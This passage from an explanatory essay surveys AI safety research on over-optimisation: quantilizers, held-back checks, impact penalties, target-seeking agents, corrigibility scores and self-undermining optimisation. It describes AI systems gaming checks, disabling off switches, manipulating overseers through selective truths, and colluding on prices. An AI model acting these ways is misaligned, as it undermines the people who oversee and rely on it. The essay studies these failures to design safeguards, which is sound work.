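The bound limits how much more common a disaster becomes, but disasters may still be too common. MIRI gives the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose one human trade in a million would cause a crash, and these trades are among the most profitable. With q at 0.1, the machine could make such a trade once in 100,000 times. With q at 0.001, it could do so once in 1,000 times, so a machine that made a thousand trades a day would cause an average of one crash a day. Even a machine that imitated human traders exactly would cause a crash about every thousand days at that speed.

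The designers may not know that the risk exists. Someone who watched 10,000 human trades would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no crash, and might conclude that the average hidden cost was close to zero. The bound would still be true, but their value for k would be far too low.

Designers who can estimate the risk some other way can use that estimate to choose q. To keep the chance of a crash below one in 100,000 per trade, q must be at least 0.1. A q this large gives up much of the benefit of optimisation, and the designers still have to think of the disaster before they can estimate its probability.

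### Setting q from evidence

Quantilizers are one kind of soft optimisation, the practice of deliberately optimising less than fully. Gillen's essay proposes deciding how much to optimise from a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on new cases like those it learned from. The simplest way to get such a bound is to hold back some cases during training and test the model on them.

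In Gillen's version, the proxy is a probability distribution over how valuable each plan might be. Its error on a plan is minus the logarithm of the density it gives to the plan's true value, so the error is large when the proxy considered that value unlikely. Suppose the average error on ordinary plans is at most B, and C is a constant that makes error + C never negative. The argument for quantilizers then gives

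average error on the chosen plans ≤ (B + C)/q − C.

Here 1/q is the largest factor by which the machine has made any plan more likely. The machine considers every way of assigning values to plans that fits this limit, and picks the distribution of plans that does best in the worst case. A better proxy lets the machine optimise harder. In Gillen's toy examples, the best distribution sometimes left out the highest-scoring plans because their values were too uncertain. A quantilizer never leaves those plans out.

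Such limits can be very loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, whose true error was about 1.8 per cent. If a proxy misjudged 1.8 per cent of plans, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would be wrong at most 18 per cent of the time. But a designer with only the theoretical bound would calculate a limit of 160 per cent, which guarantees nothing. The held-back cases must also resemble the ones the machine will be used on, so the guarantee no longer holds if readers or editors change.

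One reader of the essay argued that almost any way of restraining an optimiser is optimal against some imagined adversary, so optimality is a weak reason to choose one unless the adversary's errors resemble real ones. Another reader pointed out that developers will always be tempted to optimise a little more, and may notice the damage too late. Gillen hopes that a value of q derived from evidence will be slightly less tempting to change than one picked by hand. Gillen has since written that most of this earlier work does not represent their current views on how difficult alignment is.

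Later in 2023, Gillen and a team at AI Safety Camp, a remote research programme, studied when soft optimisation is better than maximising expected value. They concluded that it never is if the machine has the right beliefs about the goal and the proxy's errors, because maximising expected value already accounts for those errors. They also calculated that heavy-tailed errors can mislead at middling scores as well as extreme ones. When such errors came from several sources with different averages, the expected worth rose and fell more than once as the score increased.

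The case for soft optimisation therefore depends on the machine having the wrong beliefs. The team simulated a mixture of safe actions, whose scores followed their worth, and unsafe ones, whose scores did not. Unsafe actions still caused over-optimisation when the machine had only an estimate of the right beliefs. They took this as a reason to consider soft optimisers, but had not yet finished comparing them with maximisers.

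### A check the planner does not optimise

Held-back information can also test a particular plan. Gillen's later essay *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) compares over-optimisation to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but fails on new data. Developers detect overfitting by testing the model on validation data it was not trained on. Gillen suggests doing the same with goals, by describing what people want in more ways than necessary and holding some of the descriptions back.

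If someone asks for coffee, the target goal could be a hot cup on the desk in five minutes. The held-back conditions might be that the building uses a normal amount of energy, there are no loud noises and the number of people in the building stays the same. A planner looks for the best way to meet the target, and someone then checks its plan against the held-back conditions. If the plan passes, that is good evidence that it doesn't exploit a loophole, because the planner was not optimising for those conditions. If it fails, the designers have to rework the target. For the recommender, a held-back condition could be that readers become no more afraid to go out. This would catch the crime stories, provided that someone could predict their effect.

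The designers may do this themselves. If they keep reworking the target until some plan passes, they are in effect training on the validation data. Suppose every version of the target is flawed, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing a plan that passes by luck. After 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one plan has passed is 64 per cent.

If the planner predicts that someone will check its plan, it too has an incentive to look for a way past the check. For example, a recommender that predicted a survey about fear could choose stories that leave readers afraid but unwilling to admit it.

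Gillen's remedy is to build the check into the machine's goal, which becomes "pursue the target if it is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down". To find out which applies, the machine simulates a planner that is given only the target, then tests the resulting plan against the held-back conditions. The scheme depends on keeping all information about the check, including its existence, out of the simulation. Gillen thinks this is feasible because game-playing programs already simulate opponents who have less information than the programs do.

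The machine must also not want to rig the test. Gillen compares it to a patient who would not tamper with a medical test, because they need the true result to decide what to do next. One reader objected that a useful machine must prefer some passing plans to others, so it cannot value them all exactly as much as shutting down, and could then gain by influencing the result. Gillen replied that the machine may well prefer one result, but still needs the true one to know which goal to pursue. This works only if the machine treats the answer as a fact it can discover but not change, like a fact about the past. Gillen admits that this could be very difficult to specify in an advanced AI.

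As a precaution, Gillen suggests giving shutdown a higher value than the target, so that a machine that rigged the test would do so in favour of shutting down. Such a machine would be safe in this respect, but it would shut down without making the coffee.

Byrnes's worry about clever solutions applies if the held-back conditions describe what designers expect a plan to look like. For example, requiring the machine to use the kettle would exclude a better way to heat water. Gillen answers that the conditions should include only things people want, such as a quiet house. The reader agreed that holding back conditions that seem redundant does no harm, as long as a shutdown leads the organisation to find out what was wrong with the target.

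## Limiting side effects and keeping quantities in range

Gillen's held-back conditions catch only the harms that someone has thought to list, such as readers becoming afraid to go out. An impact penalty is meant to work without a list, by lowering a machine's score for any large change its actions make to what is possible in the world. Other designs limit the goal itself, giving the machine a quantity to keep in range instead of one to maximise.

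### Penalising lost options

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures an action's impact by how many states of the world become harder to reach. A robot that smashes a vase gets a large penalty because it can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole. The penalty for moving the vase to another shelf is small, since the robot can put the vase back.

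In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generalise this idea. They assume that designers will get the proxy wrong, see the results and correct it. Correcting the proxy doesn't help if the machine has already broken the vase, so the machine should stay able to serve whatever goal the designers eventually choose. Nobody knows that goal yet, but an action that makes one goal harder to achieve often makes many others harder too. The designers therefore choose some auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, and penalise changes in the machine's ability to pursue them.

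Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type Rᵢ that the machine could expect to earn after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The penalty for attainable utility preservation (AUP) is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the machine maximises

M(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets how cautious the machine is.

Consider again the week of lurid crime stories, rated 8, that leaves a reader afraid to go out, and the week of careful reports, rated 7. Suppose the company picks three auxiliary goals, and the recommender could achieve these amounts of each:

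| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After crime stories | After careful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the reader history | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Interest the reader in local events | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Help the reader plan a trip | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The crime stories have a penalty of 15 and the reports have a penalty of 2. Dividing these by the scale of 30 and multiplying by λ = 6 gives 3 and 0.4. The crime stories then score 8 − 3 = 5 and the reports score 7 − 0.4 = 6.6, so the recommender chooses the reports, even though none of the auxiliary goals is about fear.

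The reports lose 0.4 points for making the reader better informed, because AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues count both because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a machine from hiding from people who are about to switch it off, since hiding lets it keep abilities it would otherwise lose. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, adds that counting both helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. But the penalty also discourages a recommender from broadening its reader's interests.

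### Choosing the baseline

The penalty also depends on the baseline, the situation designers compare an action's effects against. One obvious baseline, the world as it was when the machine started, rewards the machine for blocking changes that other people make. Suppose a friend gets the reader interested in gardening. This changes what the recommender could achieve compared with the start, so the recommender can reduce its penalty by withholding gardening articles until the interest fades.

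Designers could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the machine had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere but can give the machine a reason to undo its own good work. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the robot is penalised for as long as the vase is whole. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

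The AUP formula uses a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares acting now with doing nothing now. A rescue then incurs a penalty only once, and doing nothing never incurs one.

This comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose people will switch a machine off after two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the machine is running. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because this value is calculated as if the machine will disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the true choice is between running indefinitely and shutting down. Turner and colleagues correct this by simulating several steps of inaction after each action before comparing the results.

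They tested these choices in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner for good, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The AUP agents used 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
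|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, compared with the start | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never acting | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, counting losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, without simulated steps | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

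The agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked the pallet, and both agents that compared it with how it would be if they had never acted put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the same baseline as AUP and penalised gains, so the results support these design choices more than they support AUP over relative reachability.

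As few as five random auxiliary functions prevented side effects. This suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue others, at least in a grid with a few objects. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task, because finishing ended the episode and any chance of pursuing the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

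Random functions seem less promising for a recommender, because most arbitrary goals in a detailed world would have little to do with the reader. Turner and colleagues expect that a few goals somewhat related to the task would work in more complicated settings. Someone would have to choose those goals, but choosing three or four broad ones is easier than listing every possible harm.

### Targets in place of maxima

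A machine with an impact penalty is still maximising something. Suppose the company would be satisfied if the reader spent about half an hour a day on the service. It could build any of these:

- A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected reading time is at least some minimum, say 20 minutes. A plan that keeps the reader on the service for ten hours also qualifies.
- A set-point regulator keeps the time as close as it can to 30 minutes, so too much reading counts against it as well as too little.
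- An aspiration-based agent makes the expected time equal to 30 minutes.

The regulator looks the safest, but it can have a reason to steer. If T is the reading time and the regulator minimises the expected squared deviation from 30, then

E[(T − 30)²] = (E[T] − 30)² + Var(T).

Once the average is 30, the regulator can improve its score only by reducing the variance, which means making the reader more regular, perhaps by discouraging holidays. The optimal predictor in the earlier example made its readers alike for the same reason.

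A target range has a similar problem. Suppose the score is 1 if the time is between 20 and 40 minutes and 0 otherwise. The expected score is then the probability of staying in the range. Although the range is bounded, the machine can always raise this probability a little further, from 99 to 99.9 per cent and then to 99.99 per cent. Unless effort or impact counts against its score, nothing limits the resources it would use to do so.

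Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues for goals modelled on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as body temperature within healthy limits. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, Pihlakas says such goals are necessary but not sufficient for safety. One objection is that a machine with a bounded goal might create a second machine with a single objective, if doing so had no downside for the first. Pihlakas replies that there would be a downside, because the first machine should have several objectives and would be responsible for whatever the second one did.

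### Hitting a target on average

An aspiration-based agent has no reason to pursue certainty for its own sake. If its target is a 95 per cent chance of staying in the range, a 99 per cent chance misses the target. SatisfIA, a project by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, develops agents of this kind. In the project's simplest setting, the agent has a correct model of the world and must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. It can do so exactly when the number lies between the lowest and highest expected totals any policy could produce.

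The agent could hit the target on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between maximising and minimising the quantity. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It might randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

To avoid such extremes, the project's basic algorithm uses intermediate actions:

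1. For each state and each action, calculate the range of expected totals that the agent could still achieve.
2. For each action, find the achievable total closest to the current target.
3. Choose one action whose total is at or below the target and one whose total is at or above it. Pick between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. When the new state is known, set a new target at the same relative position within that state's range, and repeat.

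In SatisfIA's example, an agent can buy one or two packs of three apples at a market. Walking always gets it there, so its expected number of apples can be anywhere from 3 to 6. Public transport has only a two-thirds chance of getting it there in time, so the range is 2 to 4. Suppose the target is 3 and the agent takes public transport. Since 3 is halfway between 2 and 4, its new target if it reaches the market is halfway between 3 and 6, which is 4.5. It therefore buys one pack or two with equal probability. Overall, it has a one-third chance each of coming home with 0, 3 or 6 apples, for an average of 3.

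Walking and buying one pack would also have met the target, producing 3 apples every time. Usually only one policy, or a few, will maximise a quantity, but many will achieve a given average. Designers can therefore prefer policies that are safer by some other standard, such as low impact. They could also prefer policies with less variable results, but an agent that reduced the variance as far as it could would again have an unlimited interest in certainty.

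The guarantee requires an accurate model of the world. SatisfIA also assumes that designers write the decision rule by hand rather than letting it emerge from training. That rules out a system consisting of a single trained network, such as a typical language model.

### Language models on tasks that need balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep quantities in range. It used four tasks based on themes from the grid-world tests in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024). Each task had ten trials of 100 steps. At each step, the model received a few numbers describing the situation, along with its earlier choices and the resulting rewards, and chose how much to harvest or consume.

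| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | GPT-4o-mini often took too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both sometimes pushed one quantity far above its target |
| Build up two stocks, each with diminishing rewards | Both often put everything into one stock |

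The failures usually followed a period of good performance. In one trial of the third task, GPT-4o-mini kept both quantities near their target of 100 for several steps, then began adding more and more to one of them. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and that quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. In the fourth task, telling the models that balance was beneficial helped but did not prevent every failure.

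The paper gives no failure rates. In an essay on the same experiments, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that failures began at different steps and could favour either objective, so averaging the trials would hide the failures. This is a good reason not to average the trials, but the team could still have counted how many failed, and others could do so from the published raw logs. The essay mentions that some trials went well to the end.

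Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to runaway optimisation, but the two are alike only in outcome, since a model that overshot its target was lowering its own reward. They also suggest that the models were copying patterns in their earlier answers, and this fits the published logs better. In the trial that ended almost 11,000 over target, the amounts rose in steps of five (15, 20, 25, 30, 35). In the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its ten units 5 and 5, then 6 and 4, 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1, before settling on 10 and 0 for the rest of the trial. Both look like continuations of a number sequence. Another reason for caution about the comparison with runaway optimisation is that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer, a larger share of leading reasoning models' errors came from incoherence and a smaller share from systematic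 pursuit of a wrong goal.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on newer models. Related work suggests stronger models are better at restraint. In a simulated fishery from *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 agents kept the fish stock going for all 12 months. Groups using GPT-4o-mini and several other models usually took more than 70 per cent of the fish in their first harvest, and the stock collapsed within a month or two.

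Newer models still break rules under economic pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases and found violations in 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of them, depending on the model. The pressure came from users' requests, other actors or the agent's own performance target. The rates combine all three sources, so they do not show how much harm the targets caused.

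### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi's framework, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines deference and an impact penalty with an ordinary task. The machine has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for the overseer, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Access to the off switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works.
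3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the machine tells the overseer is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a version of the AUP penalty for a machine that is uncertain about the state of the world.
5. The task: a score between −B and B.

The machine maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a safety violation. Suppose B is 1 and any irreversible action loses at least 0.1 on the fourth score. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy the paper's conditions. Waiting instead of acting raises the first term from −34 to 34, a gain of 68. Acting could gain at most 44 + 21 + 2 = 67 from truthfulness, impact and the task combined, so the machine always waits.

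Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy for such a machine is to wait, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and then do the task as well as it can. This holds even if the overseer makes mistakes or lacks information that the machine has. If developers learn the scores only approximately, or the machine plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of those errors.

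As the paper defines it, the score for access to the switch adds nothing. Any state that follows an order to switch off counts as a shutdown, so the switch can never count as broken. Defining shutdown separately would fix this.

Nayebi also extends the result to many rounds and to machines that create other machines, which must inherit the same five scores. This theorem's conditions are very strict. Each safety margin must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by B. But the smallest margin is less than α₄, and the sum is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only machines that weight a reward two steps ahead at less than about an eightieth of an immediate one, whereas Turner's agents used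 a discount factor of 0.996.

A further bound concerns the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi measures from 0 to 1. If the machine commits no violation, the probability that the loss exceeds x within T rounds is at most e^(−x²/(2T)). This bound gives little reassurance, since for a nearly total loss within 100 rounds it is about 99.5 per cent.

Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever violate these rules. But it is feasible to check whether a machine violates them within a limited number of steps.

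Nayebi needs two more assumptions to prove that people benefit on average in the single-round game, because obedience alone does not make a machine useful. The first, Caution, is that switching the machine off does no harm on average. The second, Vigilance, is that the overseer refuses every proposal that they should expect, given what they know, to be worse than switching the machine off. An overseer might fail to do this if a machine has made them easier to please. The truthfulness score rules out lies, but a machine could make a bad proposal look good by choosing which true statements to make. Developers would also have to learn the five scores from data, and Nayebi accepts that a machine could still exploit errors in them.

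## Does stabilising the environment prevent over-optimisation?

If a machine never made its overseer easier to please, the overseer's approval might stay as good a guide as it was at the start. This suggests a general argument for following a judgement while leaving the environment alone:

1. A judgement tracks the goal under the conditions in which people formed it.
2. Over-optimisation does its worst damage by leaving those conditions.
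3. An agent that does not steer stays within them.
4. Such an agent can therefore safely follow the judgement.

The argument is a reconstruction, and no author seems to have put forward all four steps together. *Why Agent Foundations?* comes close to the first two. It argues that a trained system behaves roughly well in settings not too different from its training, and that its flaws become really bad only under optimisation pressure. Some researchers who want machines to accept correction propose something like the third step. They hope that a machine could avoid disrupting the relationships that make a high score a good sign, but they offer this as a research direction, not a working design.

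### Were the original conditions good ones?

The first step assumes that people had a sound judgement to begin with. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even if the two figures are equivalent. The wording of a question is therefore one of the conditions of a judgement, and no wording is obviously neutral. The paper also cites research on how inequality shapes what people say they want from work or care. A judgement shaped in this way could stay the same for decades while tracking the wrong thing.

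A defender can reply that the argument only needs some judgements to have proved worth following, and that people can check this against the record. That is fair, but it means the first step of the argument must be tested for each judgement. If a judgement fails the test, keeping its environment stable will preserve the mistake.

### Leaving familiar conditions without changing anything

The second step is ambiguous. "Conditions" can mean the state of the environment, such as the reader's taste, or the range of cases people have judged, such as ordinary newspaper articles. A recommender that picks the highest-rated of ten million articles goes far outside that range without changing the reader. This is enough to cause extremal failure, and regressional failure occurs even among familiar articles.

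These failures are arguably milder if errors are independent of worth, since selection then at worst returns the expected worth to the average. Otherwise, selection can push the expected worth below the average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give some support to the second step, since they suspect that the strong effect applies to almost any algorithm that modifies a complex environment, even one without machine learning. They add that tests before deployment can easily miss the nonlinear effects responsible. However, they base this suggestion on a very simple model, which contains no environment for the algorithm to modify.

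A better reply is to add a limit on selection. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* recommends limited optimisation, a proxy that people keep adapting, or both. A quantilizer that does not steer would come closer to staying within familiar conditions in both senses, but it would also give up some of the best options along with the deceptive ones. The argument then rests on two separate restraints, limiting selection and not steering.

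### A world that changes anyway

Conditions can change even when an agent refrains from steering. A reader may lose a parent, move abroad or live through a war, and their old ratings may then be a poor guide to which articles are worth their time. Fronsdal separates such outside changes from tampering by the agent, and a rule against steering covers only the tampering. The agent can also change people unintentionally, as when repeated refitting drew readers towards political commentary.

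An agent that tries to keep its environment from changing ends up blocking other people's changes, as the impact-averse agent did when it stopped the pallet. It would be better for the agent to notice when conditions change and ask for a new judgement. Its safety would then no longer come from staying within the old conditions.

Other agents make this harder because they may respond to the machine itself. Demski says experience with intelligent agents is hard to generalise partly because they can break otherwise robust patterns, often on purpose.

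### Optimising among others who respond

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call an approach to AI solipsistic if it treats the world as fixed and unaffected by what the system does. In their opening scenario, three competing booking systems in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems overbook in response, and pricing systems react to the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, the restaurants are fully booked but have empty tables, even though every system has performed flawlessly by its own objective.

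Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation of this kind self-undermining. Let J_train be a policy's expected score on historical data and J_deploy its expected score after people, institutions and other machines have responded to it. With adjustable settings θ, the policy is self-undermining at θ if

∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0.

Each ∇ is the direction in which that score rises fastest. Under this condition, the adjustment that most improves the score on old data lowers the score in use.

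Suppose careful reporters tend to cite official documents, so a recommender gives a weight θ to the number of citations in an article. On old articles, this raises the average rating by 2θ − θ². But publishers respond by padding their articles with citations, and they pad more when the weight is higher, which reduces the gain to 2θ − 2θ².

| Weight θ | Gain on old articles | Gain after publishers respond |
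|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Between 0.5 and 1, increasing the weight on citations makes the recommender look better on old articles but perform worse in practice. At 1, it does no better than if it had ignored citations.

The paper gives sufficient conditions for this: the other actors respond in their own best interest, their responses vary smoothly with θ, the adjustment would help if nobody responded, and the responses lower the system's score by more than the direct gain. These conditions nearly assume the conclusion, so the result helps identify such cases but doesn't establish how common they are.

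This problem also differs from steering because it requires responses to lower the system's own score. A company whose recommender undermines itself will therefore see ratings fall and can investigate. When a recommender steers its reader by making them easier to please, the reader's response raises its score, so training and deployment both look successful while the goal suffers, and the company gets no warning from its ratings.

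Some of the paper's evidence is about this less visible problem. Trivedi and colleagues cite research finding that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, and treat it as a sign of the self-undermining property. But people who lose the skill of finding their own way rely on navigation more, and nothing in the example suggests that the system then guides them less well or scores lower.

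If the recommender could predict how publishers will respond, it would choose 0.5 in the example. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that such prediction works at scale, because large deployments create situations without precedent, people adapt to the predictions, and there are too many combinations of behaviour to model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* partly answers the point about adaptation by proving that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data. But accuracy does not determine which outcome people get, as the analyst's forecast about the bank illustrates.

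Their other objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. People affected by an important decision need a recognised way to contest it and contribute what they know. A system that imposes the outcome it has calculated takes that away.

The example is also a direct problem for the third step of the argument, because the recommender that does not steer ends up further from the original conditions than the one that does. A recommender that picks 0.5 because of how publishers would otherwise react is steering, since it keeps them as they are for the sake of its own score. One that ignores its influence and keeps refitting to the latest articles settles at 0.67, where publishers pad their articles more.

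### Does competition punish restraint?

Now suppose many recommenders draw on the same publishers, who respond to the average weight. If every recommender keeps to 0.5, each gains 0.50. If one moves to 0.75 alone, it gains 0.56, because its own choice hardly affects the publishers. Once they all choose their weights this way, they end up at 0.67 and gain 0.44 each. They would all do better if they returned to 0.5 together, but one that returns alone gains only 0.42.

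Users and regulators may abandon AI systems that behave badly, but this market pressure won't necessarily solve the problem. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperation only when partners meet repeatedly and can identify one another, reputation and punishment work, and damage builds up slowly enough for selection to act first. AI systems often deal with people anonymously or through intermediaries, and companies can retrain them or deploy them through shells that hide who is responsible. One experiment they cite found that competition between groups made language-model agents more cooperative, but it used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the favourable conditions hold by design.

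Restraint among competitors isn't always good for everyone else either. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The agents had learned not to undercut one another, which would leave customers paying more.

The position paper by Trivedi and colleagues contains no new experiments and does not estimate what restraint would cost a real company. That cost probably depends on whether customers can see the benefit. Readers may stay with a service because they notice it has stopped showing padded articles, but they would find it much harder to notice that it had refrained from changing their taste. Trivedi and colleagues favour rules and institutions that make cooperation worthwhile for each participant. In the example, an enforceable cap of 0.5 would leave every service better off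 than it is at 0.67.

### Knowing that the conditions are the same

Even if no agent is steering the environment and it seems stable, someone has to establish that conditions have not changed before relying on the old judgement. The measure they use for this is a second proxy.

The company could ask the reader to rate the same fifty test articles every month, and treat the conditions as unchanged if the average rating moves by less than 0.1 points. If it compares each month with the one before, the average can drift by almost 1.2 points in a year without being detected. Comparing each month with the first would catch that drift, but would also eventually flag a reader who has simply learned something. Steady ratings on those fifty articles are also weak evidence of how the reader would judge an unfamiliar kind of article. And a recommender scored on passing the test is rewarded for any way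 of passing it, even if the conditions have changed.

A defender can reply that the second proxy only has to show when to stop and look, not which article is best. It also stays reliable for longer if nobody optimises against it, which was the idea behind Gillen's held-back conditions. This is a good reply when people can undo the damage. In the irreversible cases that worry Maier and colleagues, a warning that comes after the conditions have changed is too late.

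### Four hard cases

The objections so far have been that stabilising may fail to keep conditions the same, but people sometimes do not want them to stay the same. The table applies the three kinds of stabilising, read literally, to four cases.

| Case | Refraining from steering | Preserving the conditions | Regulating within a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher improves a pupil's taste | Allows it, unless the teacher gains by it | Forbids it, if present taste is one of the conditions | Forbids it once taste leaves the range |
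| A doctor ends a disease | Unclear, if the doctor's score is public health | Forbids it, because old tests stop working | Keeps some disease, unless the range includes zero |
| A caretaker keeps people predictable | Forbids it only if done for the score | Allows it | Allows it |
| An overseer changes their mind on good evidence | Allows it, but gives no reason to supply the evidence | Depends on what the conditions are | Forbids large changes |

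The teacher is a hard case because a school may judge teachers by how much their pupils improve. Changing the pupil then raises the teacher's score, which counts as steering under the definition used here, even though changing pupils is the teacher's job. A narrower rule would forbid the teacher to change whoever does the scoring. That would allow lessons marked by an outside examiner but would make lessons rated by the pupil suspect. Another question is whose taste should decide. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* raises it for people deciding whether to become parents, whose values may change afterwards. They could consult the values they hold when they choose or those they will hold when they live with the result, and the two may conflict.

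In the doctor example, the proxy fails because the doctor has reduced infections. Suppose a test detects 95 per cent of infections and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. When one person in ten is infected, a positive result is correct about 68 per cent of the time. When the doctor has reduced infections to one person in a thousand, a positive result is correct about 2 per cent of the time. A machine told to preserve the conditions under which the test works would have to keep the disease common. It is better to end the disease and stop relying on the test. The failure of a proxy is therefore a reason to replace it, but not evidence that the change that made it fail was bad.

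The doctor example also shows a gap in the definition of steering. Curing patients and refusing to test them both reduce the number of recorded infections. To call only the refusal steering, someone has to know that the goal was health, not a low count. A rule against steering therefore depends on some of the knowledge of the goal that the proxy was meant to replace.

A caretaker who persuades everyone in a care home to wake, eat and rest at fixed hours passes two of the three tests, although this is the case most people would object to. The residents' approval may even be sincere, if they have forgotten that they used to like late evenings. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* treats this as a harm in its own right, arguing that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A critic objected that recommender systems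 will not necessarily try to make people predictable. Ammann agreed, and said the pressure to do so comes from predictions that influence people, combined with the economic setting in which companies use them. In a care home, that setting might be a shortage of staff.

The overseer is the part of the environment that matters most for deference. A machine should preserve the overseer's ability to respond to evidence, rather than their present opinion, because that ability is a large part of why the overseer was worth following. Preserving the opinion would mean keeping inconvenient evidence from them, while preserving the ability means providing it. A machine can also weaken this ability without trying to. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who learn their trade from an AI system's annotations, or get out of practice by relying on them, and so catch fewer of its errors. The system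 then learns from their confirmations, which are no longer an independent check.

Talking to a machine is also a poor sign that someone has received good evidence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations moved people's moral judgements in an intended direction, and that the shift lasted at least 14 days. A company could not rely on a two-week cooling-off period to undo such an effect. Persistence doesn't prove manipulation, since the effects of a good argument also last.

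For factual questions, a better test is whether the change depends on the truth. Suppose half of a machine's proposals are good. One briefing leads the overseer to approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Another leads them to approve 80 per cent of both. The first leaves the overall approval rate at 50 per cent and the second raises it to 80 per cent, but approval is evidence of quality only after the first. This test requires some proposals whose quality people can establish independently. It helps much less when the overseer has changed their mind about what is worth wanting.

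### Can anyone define legitimate influence?

The hard cases suggest that deference should permit many changes in the person being followed, but it is difficult to say which. Carroll and colleagues showed that the same numbers can represent either a conversion to conspiracy theories or a successful course of therapy. A definition of permissible changes therefore has to use information about how a change came about or what it does to the person.

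*SHAPE* (2023) defines influence broadly, as an action by one agent that causes a change in another, and regards it as acceptable unless it has some property that makes it wrongful. The paper then tries to list those properties. This approach handles ordinary teaching well, because nobody has to prove that each lesson is legitimate. Its weakness is that a new kind of manipulation counts as acceptable until someone lists the property that makes it wrongful.

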